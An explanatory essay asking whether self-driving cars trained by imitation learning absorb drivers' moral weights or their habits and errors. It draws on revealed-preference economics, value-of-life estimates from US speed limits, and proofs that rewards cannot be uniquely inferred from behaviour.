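# What imitation learning takes from human behaviour: moral weights, habits or mistakes

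## How a car learns to drive from people, and what a driver's action contains

Imitation learning is a kind of machine learning in which engineers train a system on records of what people, called demonstrators, did. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for every possible action, in each situation. Engineers use the method when they cannot specify what doing a task well means, and driving is a standard example. For about two decades, most developers built self-driving cars out of separate, hand-tuned modules for detecting objects, predicting where they would go and planning a path around them. More recently, some have switched to a single "end-to-end" neural network that learns, largely from recorded human driving, to turn camera images into steering and acceleration.

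Drivers constantly give up time for comfort and comfort for safety, and they sometimes hit a pigeon to preserve both. A car that copies them will learn some way of making the same trade-offs. It might learn the trade-offs those drivers would defend if asked, but it might also learn ones that come from their habits, limited skill and mistakes. The difference matters in practice because self-driving cars already hit animals on public roads.

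### Tesla's claim

In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the AI team at Tesla, posted a condensed version of a conference talk on X. He wrote that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", everyday versions of the philosophers' puzzle in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as writing that if the training data come from humans, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value". He argues on engineering grounds that writing human values down in code is extremely hard and that learning them from data is easier.

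His main example is a large puddle on a two-way road, which a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane and a rule for avoiding puddles are both sensible, but here they conflict. The right choice depends on how far ahead the driver can see and whether anything is coming. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), the talk the post is based on, gives an even plainer example. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and how early is too early depends on what people like, which changes with the speed and the situation.

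In one clip, a Tesla waits while some chickens cross the road, and keeps waiting for a straggler, although by Elluswamy's account there was no risk of a collision. In another, an empty Tesla meets some geese in its way, reverses and drives round them. These clips may not be about values. In the post, according to the full text in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Elluswamy used the birds to argue that a separate perception module has no good way to pass on an uncertain estimate of what a goose intends. In a June talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) presented the same birds as a value judgment. Both readings are fair. To wait for a chicken, a car must predict that the bird will cross and also treat letting it cross as worth the delay, so a car that drove on might have failed at either.

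Elluswamy's own talks also complicate the claim. Tesla does not train by imitation alone. In a February talk also titled *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) said that the network must find the reasons for the human's actions "or whatever optimized the reward". The quoted phrase refers to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a score, and the 2025 post ended by proposing to use it on a large scale in Tesla's simulator. So the patience with the straggling chicken may come partly from a score that engineers chose. The fleet also produces about 500 years of driving a day, most of it dull, and Tesla trains on a selection, so somebody decides whose driving the network learns from. In June 2026 Elluswamy described the worst human drivers as people who do "horrible things for no good reason", and attributed the computer's safety partly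 to its never being distracted. If he is right, the raw records contain a good deal of behaviour that nobody values alongside behaviour that reflects human values, and Tesla needs some way to separate the two.

### Copying the action

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning and the closest to what the claim describes. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, who worked with recorded highway traffic, define a demonstration as a chain of pairs: a state, the action the driver took in it, the next state, the next action. For a Tesla, the state might be 30 seconds of video from seven or eight cameras, along with speed, map and route. The action is the next bit of steering and acceleration. Training then runs like this:

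1. Feed a recorded state s to the network, which returns a probability π(a|s) for each action a.
2. Look up what the driver did, and compute −log π(a|s) for that action. If the network gave it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. If the network gave it 0.1, the penalty is 2.30.
3. Average the penalty over many recorded pairs. That average is the loss.
4. Adjust the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and start again.

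For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the network outputs a bell curve instead of a list of probabilities, and the penalty depends on the curve's height at the angle the driver chose.

Suppose the records contain 100 nearly identical scenes with a dog at the edge of the road, and the drivers braked in 70 of them. The loss over those scenes is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives braking a probability of 0.7. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.76. A well-trained clone therefore reproduces the frequencies in its data. The formula includes the situation and the action but not the driver's reason, so the 30 drivers who kept going affect the network in the same way whether they disliked dogs or were adjusting the radio.

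The car's behaviour depends on how engineers use the probabilities. If the car always takes the most probable action, it will brake for every dog in such a scene, and the 30 drivers who kept going will have no effect on its behaviour. If 70 of the 100 drivers had kept going instead, the car would never brake. Always taking the most probable action therefore removes rare mistakes, but it makes the car repeat any mistake that most drivers make.

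Cloning also adds errors that no demonstrator made, so a cloned car that hits a dog may not be copying anyone. A small inaccuracy takes the car slightly off any line that a human drove, into a state the records don't cover, where the next inaccuracy is likely to be larger. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe how these errors build up until the policy cannot recover. The network can also learn to respond to the wrong cue. In *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, a reply to Elluswamy's post, the blogger qwagrox uses the puddle as an example. A network that has learned to steer away from large dark reflective patches might swerve just as readily for a sheet of black plastic. Elluswamy accepts the danger and says that Tesla works to avoid such spurious correlations.

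### Guessing the aim

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function behind a person's actions, which is a score for outcomes or actions that stands for what the person wants. In its basic form, the researcher guesses a reward function, works out how someone pursuing it would behave, compares that with the records, and adjusts the guess until the two match. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the field in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the largest published application they know of is route choice in Google Maps. Its developers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the quality of the recommended routes rose by 16 to 24 per cent. The main attraction of an inferred reward is that it can guide a system through situations the records never covered.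 However, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrators were maximising something, given what they believed, whereas cloning doesn't need to assume that they chose well. Even with that assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and this ambiguity can be proved mathematically when the researcher assumes nothing about how people get from aims to actions.

### One driver and one dog

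A car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when a dog runs out 20 metres ahead. The driver does not brake, and 1.4 seconds later the car hits the dog. The training file gains a state and an action. Very different drivers could have put them there:

- one who counts a dog's life for less than the jolt and delay of a hard stop;
- one who never saw the dog, because of low sun or a phone;
- one who saw it and thought it was further off, or would clear the lane in time;
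- one who saw it, wanted to stop, and needed a second and a half to get a foot to the pedal;
- one who has driven this road for twenty years, where the dogs always get out of the way, and who no longer decides anything at this corner;
- one who is fond of dogs, but had a lorry close behind and children in the back seat;
- one who believes, rightly or wrongly, that the law blames whoever brakes hard for an animal.

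Moral weight means how much the demonstrator, on reflection, counts harm to one party against harm to another or against an inconvenience such as delay. By that definition, only the driver who minds the jolt more than the dog's death has clearly shown a low moral weight for dogs. The driver with the lorry behind was weighing lives too, and may value the dog's highly. Most of the rest of the list belongs to the planner, which is everything that turns a person's aims into actions: perception, beliefs, skill, habits and biases. Failing to see the dog because of a phone is a lapse, which is an unintended action or, as here, an unintended failure to act. Habit is harder to classify, because the driver with twenty years' experience did not mean to kill a dog but did not slip either, and might or might not defend the habit if someone pointed it out. The driver who fears the law may be acting on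 weights that a legislator chose.

A clone can learn some of these causes. A rear camera shows the lorry, so the network can learn that people brake less with a lorry behind them. Cameras that face the road cannot show where the driver was looking or what the driver believed about the law. When the cause is out of view, the training data shows drivers acting differently in the same scene, and the network can only treat the difference as chance.

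We can learn how much a driver values a dog's life by asking the driver or by looking at what the driver did. The first method gives a stated preference, inferred from what people say they would choose or approve of, and the second gives a revealed preference, inferred from what they chose. The driver with the phone would probably say, and believe, that they always brake for dogs. Their behaviour, taken as a revealed preference, implies that they value a dog's life less than the effort of pressing the brake. People do flatter themselves when they answer questions, so behaviour is sometimes better evidence than their answers, but in this case it would be wrong to read the driver's inattention as indifference to the dog.

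### From choices to numbers

Economists and machine-learning researchers both rely heavily on the logit model to turn many such events into a measurement. Rawat and Rust show how the two fields arrived at it separately. With two options, the log odds of choosing one equal its value advantage over the other, divided by σ, a noise scale that measures how erratic the choices are.

Suppose a driver values sparing the dog at 5 units and avoiding a hard stop at 3, which gives braking an advantage of 2. With a noise scale σ of 1, the log odds of braking are 2, and the driver brakes 88 per cent of the time. Doubling the noise scale lowers the log odds to 1, so the driver brakes 73 per cent of the time despite valuing the dog just as much. The probability of braking approaches 100 per cent as σ shrinks towards zero and 50 per cent as σ grows very large.

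Now run the calculation backwards, as anyone studying real drivers has to. An observer sees braking 73 per cent of the time, assumes a noise scale of 1, and concludes that braking has an advantage of 1, half the true figure. More noise makes every preference look weaker. Worse, at least three kinds of driver fit the observation equally well:

| Driver | Advantage of braking | Noise scale | Dogs not seen | Brakes |
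|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference, steady choices | 1 | 1 | none | 73% |
| Stronger preference, erratic choices | 2 | 2 | none | 73% |
| Brakes for every dog they see | very large | 1 | 27% | 73% |

Comparing two parties cancels the noise only if the noise scale is the same for both. If braking has an advantage of 6 for a child and 2 for a dog, the log odds of braking are then in a ratio of three to one, whatever the scale. But dogs are low and fast, and drivers may well expect them less than children. If the noise scale is 1 for children and 2 for dogs, the log odds become 6 and 1, and the child appears to count six times as much as the dog. A factor of two in that ratio comes from drivers' perception rather than their values.

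Researchers also disagree somewhat about what the noise is. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' version, people always pick the best option and only look erratic because the analyst cannot see everything they see. The "noise" could then be the lorry, if the driver saw it and the analyst did not. Much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning instead treats randomness as part of people's aim, as if they liked to vary their choices. Neither version describes a driver who looked away and missed the dog, because that driver would drive on every time rather than choose at random between braking and driving on.

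Elluswamy's claim could therefore turn out in three ways. First, driving records may mostly reflect moral weights, so a car that copies people inherits what they care about, including weights on animals that some of them would be embarrassed to make public. Second, the records may mostly reflect habits and errors. The same drivers would then have acted differently with a clearer view and another second to think, and they would not want a car to learn from what they did. Third, weights and errors may be so mixed that driving records alone cannot separate them, however much driving the fleet collects, and anyone who wants the weights will need another kind of evidence.

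## Economists on whether choices reveal preferences

Inferring moral weights from driving records depends on the idea that choices reveal preferences, which economists have argued about since 1938. That year, the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer behaviour on purchases alone. The older theory rested on utility, a quantity that consumers supposedly maximise but nobody knew how to measure. Samuelson hoped to rid economics of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept", as Isaac quotes him in a set of lecture notes. Isaac adds that by 1947 Samuelson accepted that the two approaches could complement each other. Other economists and philosophers have continued to disagree about what a choice shows.

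### What consistency shows

Samuelson replaced utility with a rule about choices, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that under this rule, someone who has chosen x when y was available cannot choose y on another occasion when x is available. The rule does not refer to what the person wants. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces what followed. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a further restriction and proved that anyone whose purchases obey the restrictions behaves like someone maximising a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. Although the programme was meant to remove utility from economics, it produced tools for computing utility, which economists now use to predict choices that nobody has yet observed.

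The theorems do not account for motives. A driver who brakes for every dog but never for a pigeon is choosing consistently, and a utility function that ranks a dog above a smooth ride and a pigeon below it fits these choices. The same function fits a driver who would gladly spare pigeons but has never noticed one in time.

Consistency is also a weaker test than it seems, because someone has to decide which situations count as the same, and the axiom doesn't specify how. A driver who brakes for a dog on Monday but drives on when one appears on Tuesday breaks the axiom if braking was the same option on both days, but not if an icy road made it a different option on Tuesday.

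The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives a well-known example of why choices may not reveal preferences. A guest who sees one apple left on the table takes nothing, but with two apples on the table, the same guest takes one. These choices seem inconsistent, because the guest turned down an apple in favour of nothing and then took one when taking nothing was still an option. Anyone who knows that it is polite to leave the last apple can see that both choices are sensible, but the record of choices does not include that rule.

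Manners can also hide a preference. Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) illustrates this with the prisoners' dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. Suppose both keep quiet because they follow a code. An observer who infers preferences from behaviour will conclude that each prefers silence, when each would still rather confess and go free. Similarly, each of two oncoming drivers sees better on full beam, whatever the other does, but both do better if both dip their headlights. A record of drivers dipping their lights shows that they follow the custom, but not how much any of them minds dazzling a stranger.

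In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen separated two reasons for helping someone. Sympathy means that the other person's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping them also helps you. Commitment means that you think the suffering is wrong and act against it even if that leaves you worse off. Commitment is a serious problem for economists who use choices to measure the chooser's welfare. It's less of a problem for someone looking for moral weights, since a driver who stops for a hedgehog on principle does give the hedgehog some weight. Sen's rule-followers are harder to interpret, because a driver who stops at a crossing may be acting out of concern for the pedestrian, obedience to the law or fear of a fine, and the stop looks the same in each case.

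### What the driver believed

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, and others have raised a different objection, that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. Beck retells an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado cream. Someone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's next meal badly. The driver who hit the dog after misjudging its distance also acted on a false belief.

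Beck sets out a second standard argument, about what causes choices. Economists often say that people chose something because they preferred it. If a preference is just a pattern of choices, this explanation amounts to "they chose it because they chose it". Hausman instead treats a preference as a ranking in the person's mind that takes into account everything the person considers relevant and, together with beliefs, causes the choice.

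The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the best-known reply in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). They argue that economics and psychology address different questions and need different concepts. On their view, a utility function organises economists' data on choices and describes nothing in anyone's head, so no brain scan could refute it. A reviewer on Econlib (2006) accepts the core of this argument, noting that a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics immune to psychology by definition.

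Others deny that economists work this way. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard theory has content that no choice procedure could reveal, and that economists already fill the gap with other evidence. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) compare preferences to electrons, which physicists cannot see but still take to be real.

Thoma (2020) gives a more careful defence in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, conceding the point about Sam and accepting that an economist must describe a person's options as the person saw them. Sam chose "a spoonful of avocado cream", so the economist should infer a preference for avocado cream. Beck reports that Thoma requires such descriptions to fit the person's beliefs and to include any perceived feature that would change the person's choice. Thoma holds that once the options are described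 correctly, a preference can still be nothing more than a pattern in choices. Beck objects to the second requirement, arguing that a feature changes someone's choice because the person cares about it, so an economist who decides which features to include is already drawing on the person's motives.

In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma proposes first finding the preferences that best capture a set of choices, at whatever level of detail works, and then asking which states of mind explain the pattern. Thoma expects the explanation will usually involve something cruder and more partial than the preferences in the model.

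That is a reasonable way to do economics, but it does not support the claim that a car trained on human driving has learned human values. Such a car has completed Thoma's first step. Rawat and Rust compare imitation learning with what econometricians call reduced-form work, which summarises behaviour without inferring preferences. Reduced-form models can predict well in conditions like those in the data, but economists cannot use them to judge whether a change would leave people better off. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) makes the same distinction for travel. A model can reproduce the routes people take today without recovering their preferences, and it may still fail to predict what happens after a road closes.

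### Considered preferences

Many economists accept that choices reflect both wants and mistakes, and try to identify when the mistakes are large. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, contrast revealed preferences with normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. When a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, the choice reveals a preference that everyone should respect. But a worker who puts a whole pension into the employer's shares may just be confused about the risk, since workers in surveys rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund.

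Their clearest evidence comes from pension enrolment. At four companies where new staff had to sign up for the pension plan, between 25 and 43 per cent had joined after six months. Once the companies enrolled staff automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86 and 96 per cent. It is implausible that anyone's interest in a pension depends on the employer's default. Laibson (2010), one of the same economists, gives figures in a lecture for three ways of offering such a plan. About 50 per cent join when they have to tick a box to do so, 70 per cent when they have to choose either way, and 90 per cent when enrolment is automatic. Laibson then asks which of the three is the normative preference, a question that can't be answered from the figures alone.

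Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that choices and interests have come apart:

- the person accepted a default instead of choosing;
- the problem was complicated;
- the person had little experience of the results;
- someone was marketing one of the options;
- the costs and benefits fell at different times.

Driving shows several of these. Many drivers take their speed from the traffic around them, which works like a default. It is hard to calculate how a small change in speed alters the arrival time and the chance of killing someone. Drivers learn little about that chance from experience, because most never kill anyone, and a near miss often leaves them on time and unharmed. They may not learn much from other people's disasters either. When the energy company Enron and two other large American firms collapsed and wiped out their employees' holdings of company stock, workers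 elsewhere did little to reduce their own.

Timing also matters, as an example from Beshears and colleagues shows. A person can give up 4 units now to gain 6 later, and counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. In advance, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so the action is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and the person plans to do it. When the moment comes, the loss is immediate, so the action is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person doesn't do it. Similarly, a driver might resolve every evening to set off ten minutes earlier, then stay in bed every morning and speed to work, and the car's logs would record only the speeding.

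Beshears and colleagues offer six methods for identifying normative preferences, which include asking people, making them choose actively and looking at what they choose once they are experienced or well informed. They call none of these methods ideal. The most ambitious is structural estimation, in which the economist fits one model of both tastes and biases, then states which parts of it count as normative preferences. That last step is an ethical judgment that more data cannot settle.

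Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid claims about hidden interests. They describe every decision as a set of options plus "ancillary conditions", features of the setting, such as the default or the time of choosing, that may sway the person but shouldn't matter to someone deciding on the person's behalf. They say that x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. This rule ranks two options only when the person's choices between them don't conflict. Bernheim and Rangel prove that its rankings are never circular, and that no rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling the person's choices.

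To tell an ancillary condition from a real difference between options, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that the person hands the decision to somebody else and asking what would stay the same. The colour of a car, for example, stays the same whoever picks it. They had social planners in mind, but the test suits self-driving cars well because a passenger really does hand over the decision. If a lorry is close behind when a dog runs out, it will be there whoever is driving, so it belongs in the description of the options. The driver's phone and the low sun in the driver's eyes no longer apply when the car takes over, so they are ancillary conditions. By this test, a car that has learned to brake less often because drivers get distracted has wrongly copied the effect of an ancillary condition.

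The criterion is less useful for finding the weights. In the earlier example, drivers braked for a dog in 70 of 100 similar scenes. If they are treated as one person, neither braking nor driving on is unambiguously chosen, so the criterion can't rank the two. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard choices made when something confused or manipulated the person. If the 30 drivers who kept going were all distracted, discarding their choices leaves only choices to brake. But the analyst first has to know that they were distracted. Some conflicts remain even with full information. When people choose one way in advance and another way in the moment, some economists trust the calmer choice, and others think that only the person in the moment properly feels what is at stake. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice cannot resolve this disagreement.

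Bernheim and Rangel cite Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin for the claim that choices alone cannot identify preferences. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) shows that, with a modest added assumption, bets on random events can reveal mistakes. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times running, and someone prefers winning $100 on tails to winning $110 on heads. This person might enjoy winning on tails. But if we assume that a dollar is worth the same whichever way the coin lands, the only explanation left is a false belief that tails is due. The method requires the true odds and an assumption about what people couldn't plausibly care about, both of which are available for many questions about driving.

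All of this assumes that people have considered preferences underneath their errors, which Infante et al. doubt. They argue that economists who correct people's choices treat each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and assume that the agent would have coherent preferences if the errors were removed. That worry seems fair for many small trade-offs. A driver may never have formed a view on how many seconds of delay a squirrel's life is worth, so removing distraction and haste might not uncover a definite preference. The worry is much less convincing for a driver who hit a dog while looking at a phone and is horrified.

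### The case against asking

Asking people what they value is an alternative to interpreting their behaviour, but economists have long distrusted the answers because a person who says yes to a hypothetical question doesn't have to pay. They usually test the answers by asking some people what they would pay for something, and asking others, or the same people later, to pay with real money. The amount by which the hypothetical figure exceeds the real one is called hypothetical bias.

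John List and Craig Gallet (2001) pooled 29 experiments comparing hypothetical and real valuations in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* and found that people overstated their values about threefold on average. James Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, used 28 studies that had elicited both values in the same way. Across 83 comparisons, the median hypothetical value was only 1.35 times the real one, a fairly mild exaggeration, but a few very large gaps raised the mean to 2.6.

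If people tripled every value they reported in a survey, the moral weights would stay the same, because a dog would still count for the same fraction of a child. But List and Gallet found less exaggeration for private goods, which only the buyer enjoys, than for public goods such as an unspoiled landscape. This suggests that people would exaggerate their concern for wildlife more than their concern for damage to their own car, so a survey would overstate the relative weight they give to wildlife. Surveys on whom a self-driving car should spare call for the same caution, because respondents never have to ride in the car.

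Real money fixes that problem but creates another. A market price reflects what buyers will give up to get something for themselves. When someone drives fast past a school, the driver saves a minute and a child bears most of the danger. This choice shows how much the driver will give up to protect someone else's child, which is one thing we might want to know. It doesn't show what the child's safety is worth to the child or the parents, who had no say. Nor do prices show what a hedgehog's safety is worth to the hedgehog, which has no money to bid. People also don't necessarily think their private choices should determine the rules. Someone who speeds may sincerely vote for lower speed limits.

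Beshears and colleagues discuss a large gap between two discount rates. Households' saving decisions imply that they discount the future at about 5 per cent a year. The Stern report of 2006, an influential report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1 per cent, on the ground that future generations deserve the same consideration as our own. Harm a century from now counts for less than 1 per cent of its size at the first rate and about 90 per cent at the second. Households' choices about their own pensions can't show which rate is right, because the people who would suffer the harm aren't the ones saving.

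Neither people's answers nor their behaviour is always the better evidence of what they prefer. Answers are suspect when people give up nothing by sounding generous, as is behaviour when people misjudge what they are doing or someone else bears the consequences. Economists sometimes estimate preferences from both at once so that each can correct the other.

### What the 65 mph limit implied

Driving speed is a good test of the two views because every driver trades time against the risk of death. Economists express this trade as the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. This figure measures what many people would pay to avoid small risks, not the price they put on a particular person's life.

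In 1987 the US government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone treated this as an experiment in how many deaths states would accept to save time. They estimated that where the limit rose, actual speeds increased by only about 2.5 miles an hour, or 4 per cent, while the death rate rose by roughly 35 per cent. In the 21 adopting states with complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third.

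The $1.54 million figure is an upper bound on the value that states placed on a life when they raised their speed limits. Ashenfelter and Greenstone assume that these states valued the hours saved more than the lives lost. A state that valued a life at $3 million would have kept the old limit, because raising it would have meant giving up $3 million to gain $1.54 million. To estimate the value itself, Ashenfelter and Greenstone modelled why some states adopted the higher limit and others didn't. Their estimates were generally lower than $1.54 million, but very imprecise.

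The decision-makers here were states. Studying states has one advantage over studying drivers, because a state government answers both to the people who might die and to the people who want to get home sooner. But the $1.54 million is therefore weak evidence of how any individual driver weighs a life. The figure may also reflect lobbying, or impatience with a limit that many drivers were already ignoring.

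Hausman's point about belief applies to states too. The legislators chose before anyone had measured the effect. Suppose they expected deaths to rise by 10 per cent when the true figure was 35, and were right about the hours. They would have expected to gain about 440,000 hours for each life lost, so their decision is consistent with any value of a life up to about $5.4 million. That ceiling is three and a half times higher because the legislators' expectations were wrong, though their values are the same in both calculations.

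### Misjudging the minutes

Individual drivers make a similar mistake about time, which psychologists have studied closely. Going faster over a distance D saves D/v₁ − D/v₂, where v₁ is the old speed and v₂ the new one. Because speed is in the denominator, an extra 10 kilometres an hour saves much more time at low speed than at high speed. Over 10 kilometres, going from 30 to 40 kilometres an hour saves five minutes, while going from 110 to 120 saves 27 seconds.

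Ola Svenson, a Swedish psychologist who has studied judgments of time savings since 1970, found that people overestimate the time they would save by speeding up when they are already going fast and underestimate it when they are going slowly. In *Decisions among Time Saving Options* (2008), Svenson explains this by a rule of thumb in which people judge the saving by the proportional increase in speed and neglect how little time the journey would have taken at the original speed. Eyal Peer's *Speeding and the Time-Saving Bias* (2010) linked the error to speeding. Drivers who misjudged the saving from an already high speed also gave higher estimates of the speed they needed to arrive on time, sometimes above the legal limit. Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires. Commuters who have driven the same road many times may do better, though few of them time the drive at two steady speeds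 to compare.

A hypothetical driver values an hour at $20 and anyone's life at $12 million. The driver estimates the hours saved by speeding up with a simple version of Svenson's rule, D(v₂ − v₁)/(50v₂), where D is the distance in kilometres and v₁ and v₂ are the starting and higher speeds in kilometres an hour. The estimate is exactly right at a starting speed of 50, but it is twice the true saving at 100 and only 60 per cent of it at 30. The driver knows the true risks and, on each of two roads, is just barely willing to drive at the higher speed.

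| Choice | Time saved | Worth | Added risk of a death | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 60 km at 120 instead of 100 km/h: believed | 12 minutes | $4.00 | 1 in 3 million | $12 million |
| Motorway: actual | 6 minutes | $2.00 | 1 in 3 million | $6 million |
| Village, 3 km at 40 instead of 30 km/h: believed | 54 seconds | $0.30 | 1 in 40 million | $12 million |
| Village: actual | 90 seconds | $0.50 | 1 in 40 million | $20 million |

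The driver values villagers on foot and other motorists equally, but gets the arithmetic about time wrong. An economist who has the speeds, the risks and an accurate clock will calculate the "actual" rows, where the driver seems to value a life at $6 million on the motorway and $20 million in the village. The whole difference comes from the driver's error, but the economist might well conclude that the driver cares more than three times as much about the villagers as about other motorists.

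More data would not help, since observing a million trips by this driver would only make us more confident in the same two wrong estimates. Kőszegi and Rabin's approach might help. If we assume that the driver values a minute saved equally in the village and on the motorway, and values a life equally in both places, then the mismatch between $6 million and $20 million reveals the error. But someone measuring moral weights wants to find out whether the second assumption is true, so it would be better to ask drivers how many minutes they think they are saving.

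A car that copied this driver would go faster on motorways and more slowly in villages than the driver's own values justify. Asking the driver "how fast would you drive here?" can lead to the same error, because the answer contains the same miscalculation. A question that states the minutes saved and the risk avoids the miscalculation, but it is hypothetical.

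## What can be proved about reading values from behaviour

The economists mostly argued from examples. Computer scientists have since turned part of the dispute into mathematics. They imagine an observer with unlimited records of a person's behaviour and ask what that observer could infer about what the person wants. The answer depends almost entirely on what the observer is allowed to assume about how people turn their aims into actions.

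### Different rewards, same driving

Suppose first that the observer knows the driver follows the logit model exactly, and that both of them know what every action leads to. Even then, two ambiguities remain.

Multiplying every value and the noise scale by ten leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. The ratios between moral weights also stay the same, as long as the same noise scale applies throughout.

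The other ambiguity concerns when rewards arrive, and it is less innocent. Rawat and Rust describe a way of altering a reward function that never alters behaviour, known as potential shaping. Take any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s′ is the next situation, E is an average over what might happen, and β is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts now. Over a whole journey the additions cancel, because whatever h adds at one step it subtracts at the next. Only the value of h at the starting point remains. Since that value is the same whatever the driver does, every plan's total reward shifts by the same amount and the best plan doesn't change.

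Here is what that can do to a dog. A driver sees one ahead. Braking leaves a 10 per cent chance of hitting it, and driving on leaves a 60 per cent chance. The two reward functions below differ only by potential shaping, with h set to −10 once the car has hit the dog and to 0 everywhere else. (I ignore discounting.)

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | −3 | −4 |
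| Driving on | 0 | −6 |
| Hitting the dog | −10 | 0 |

Under the first, braking is worth −3 − 1 = −4 and driving on is worth −6. The totals are the same under the second. With a noise scale of 1, both drivers brake 88 per cent of the time, so no amount of footage from this road could tell them apart. But the second driver doesn't mind a dead dog at all and only dislikes driving on when a dog is near.

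If the car has a horn that reliably sends dogs back to the kerb, the first driver no longer has a reason to brake and does so only 5 per cent of the time, while the second still brakes 88 per cent of the time. So the ambiguity has no effect until circumstances change, and then a system that inferred the wrong reward will behave wrongly.

Rawat and Rust point out an even less informative solution, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the driver takes it. In the example, the reward would be −0.13 for braking and −2.13 for driving on. This reward function fits any behaviour perfectly because it only restates that behaviour.

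One remedy assumes that the reward for one action in each situation is already known and works out the other rewards from it. If that assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the records perfectly, so they won't reveal the mistake. A better remedy is to watch the same person in a different environment, as with the horn. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose the environments, which is realistic in a driving simulator, where road conditions are easy to change but hiring drivers is expensive. Their method tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts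 of the reward that are still unknown. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested.

These results require the demonstrator to be optimal apart from a known amount of noise. Villin and colleagues show that other shortcomings add an error proportional to their size. The demonstrator also has to understand the new environment. A driver who doesn't trust the horn will keep braking, and an observer who assumes the driver trusts it will mistake them for the second driver.

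An observer who knows what people value can sometimes infer their beliefs from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could assume that servers wanted to win the game, and so could infer what the servers believed about where to aim. An observer who knows people's beliefs can likewise learn something about their values. The inference is difficult when the observer knows neither.

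### Any values fit any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what behaviour can reveal about people's values without the assumption that people are nearly rational. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and the planner p is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies how the person would act in every possible situation. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, so watching for longer would add nothing.

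Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R.

Armstrong and Mindermann go on to construct three pairs that fit every possible policy. Applied to a driver who brakes for the dogs they see and drives over pigeons, the pairs look like this:

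| Planner | Reward | The driver this describes |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and drives by reflex |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Wanted every single thing they did, including hitting the dog they never saw |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do and always does it |

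The middle row is revealed preference taken literally. The top row is what you get by treating all driving as habit.

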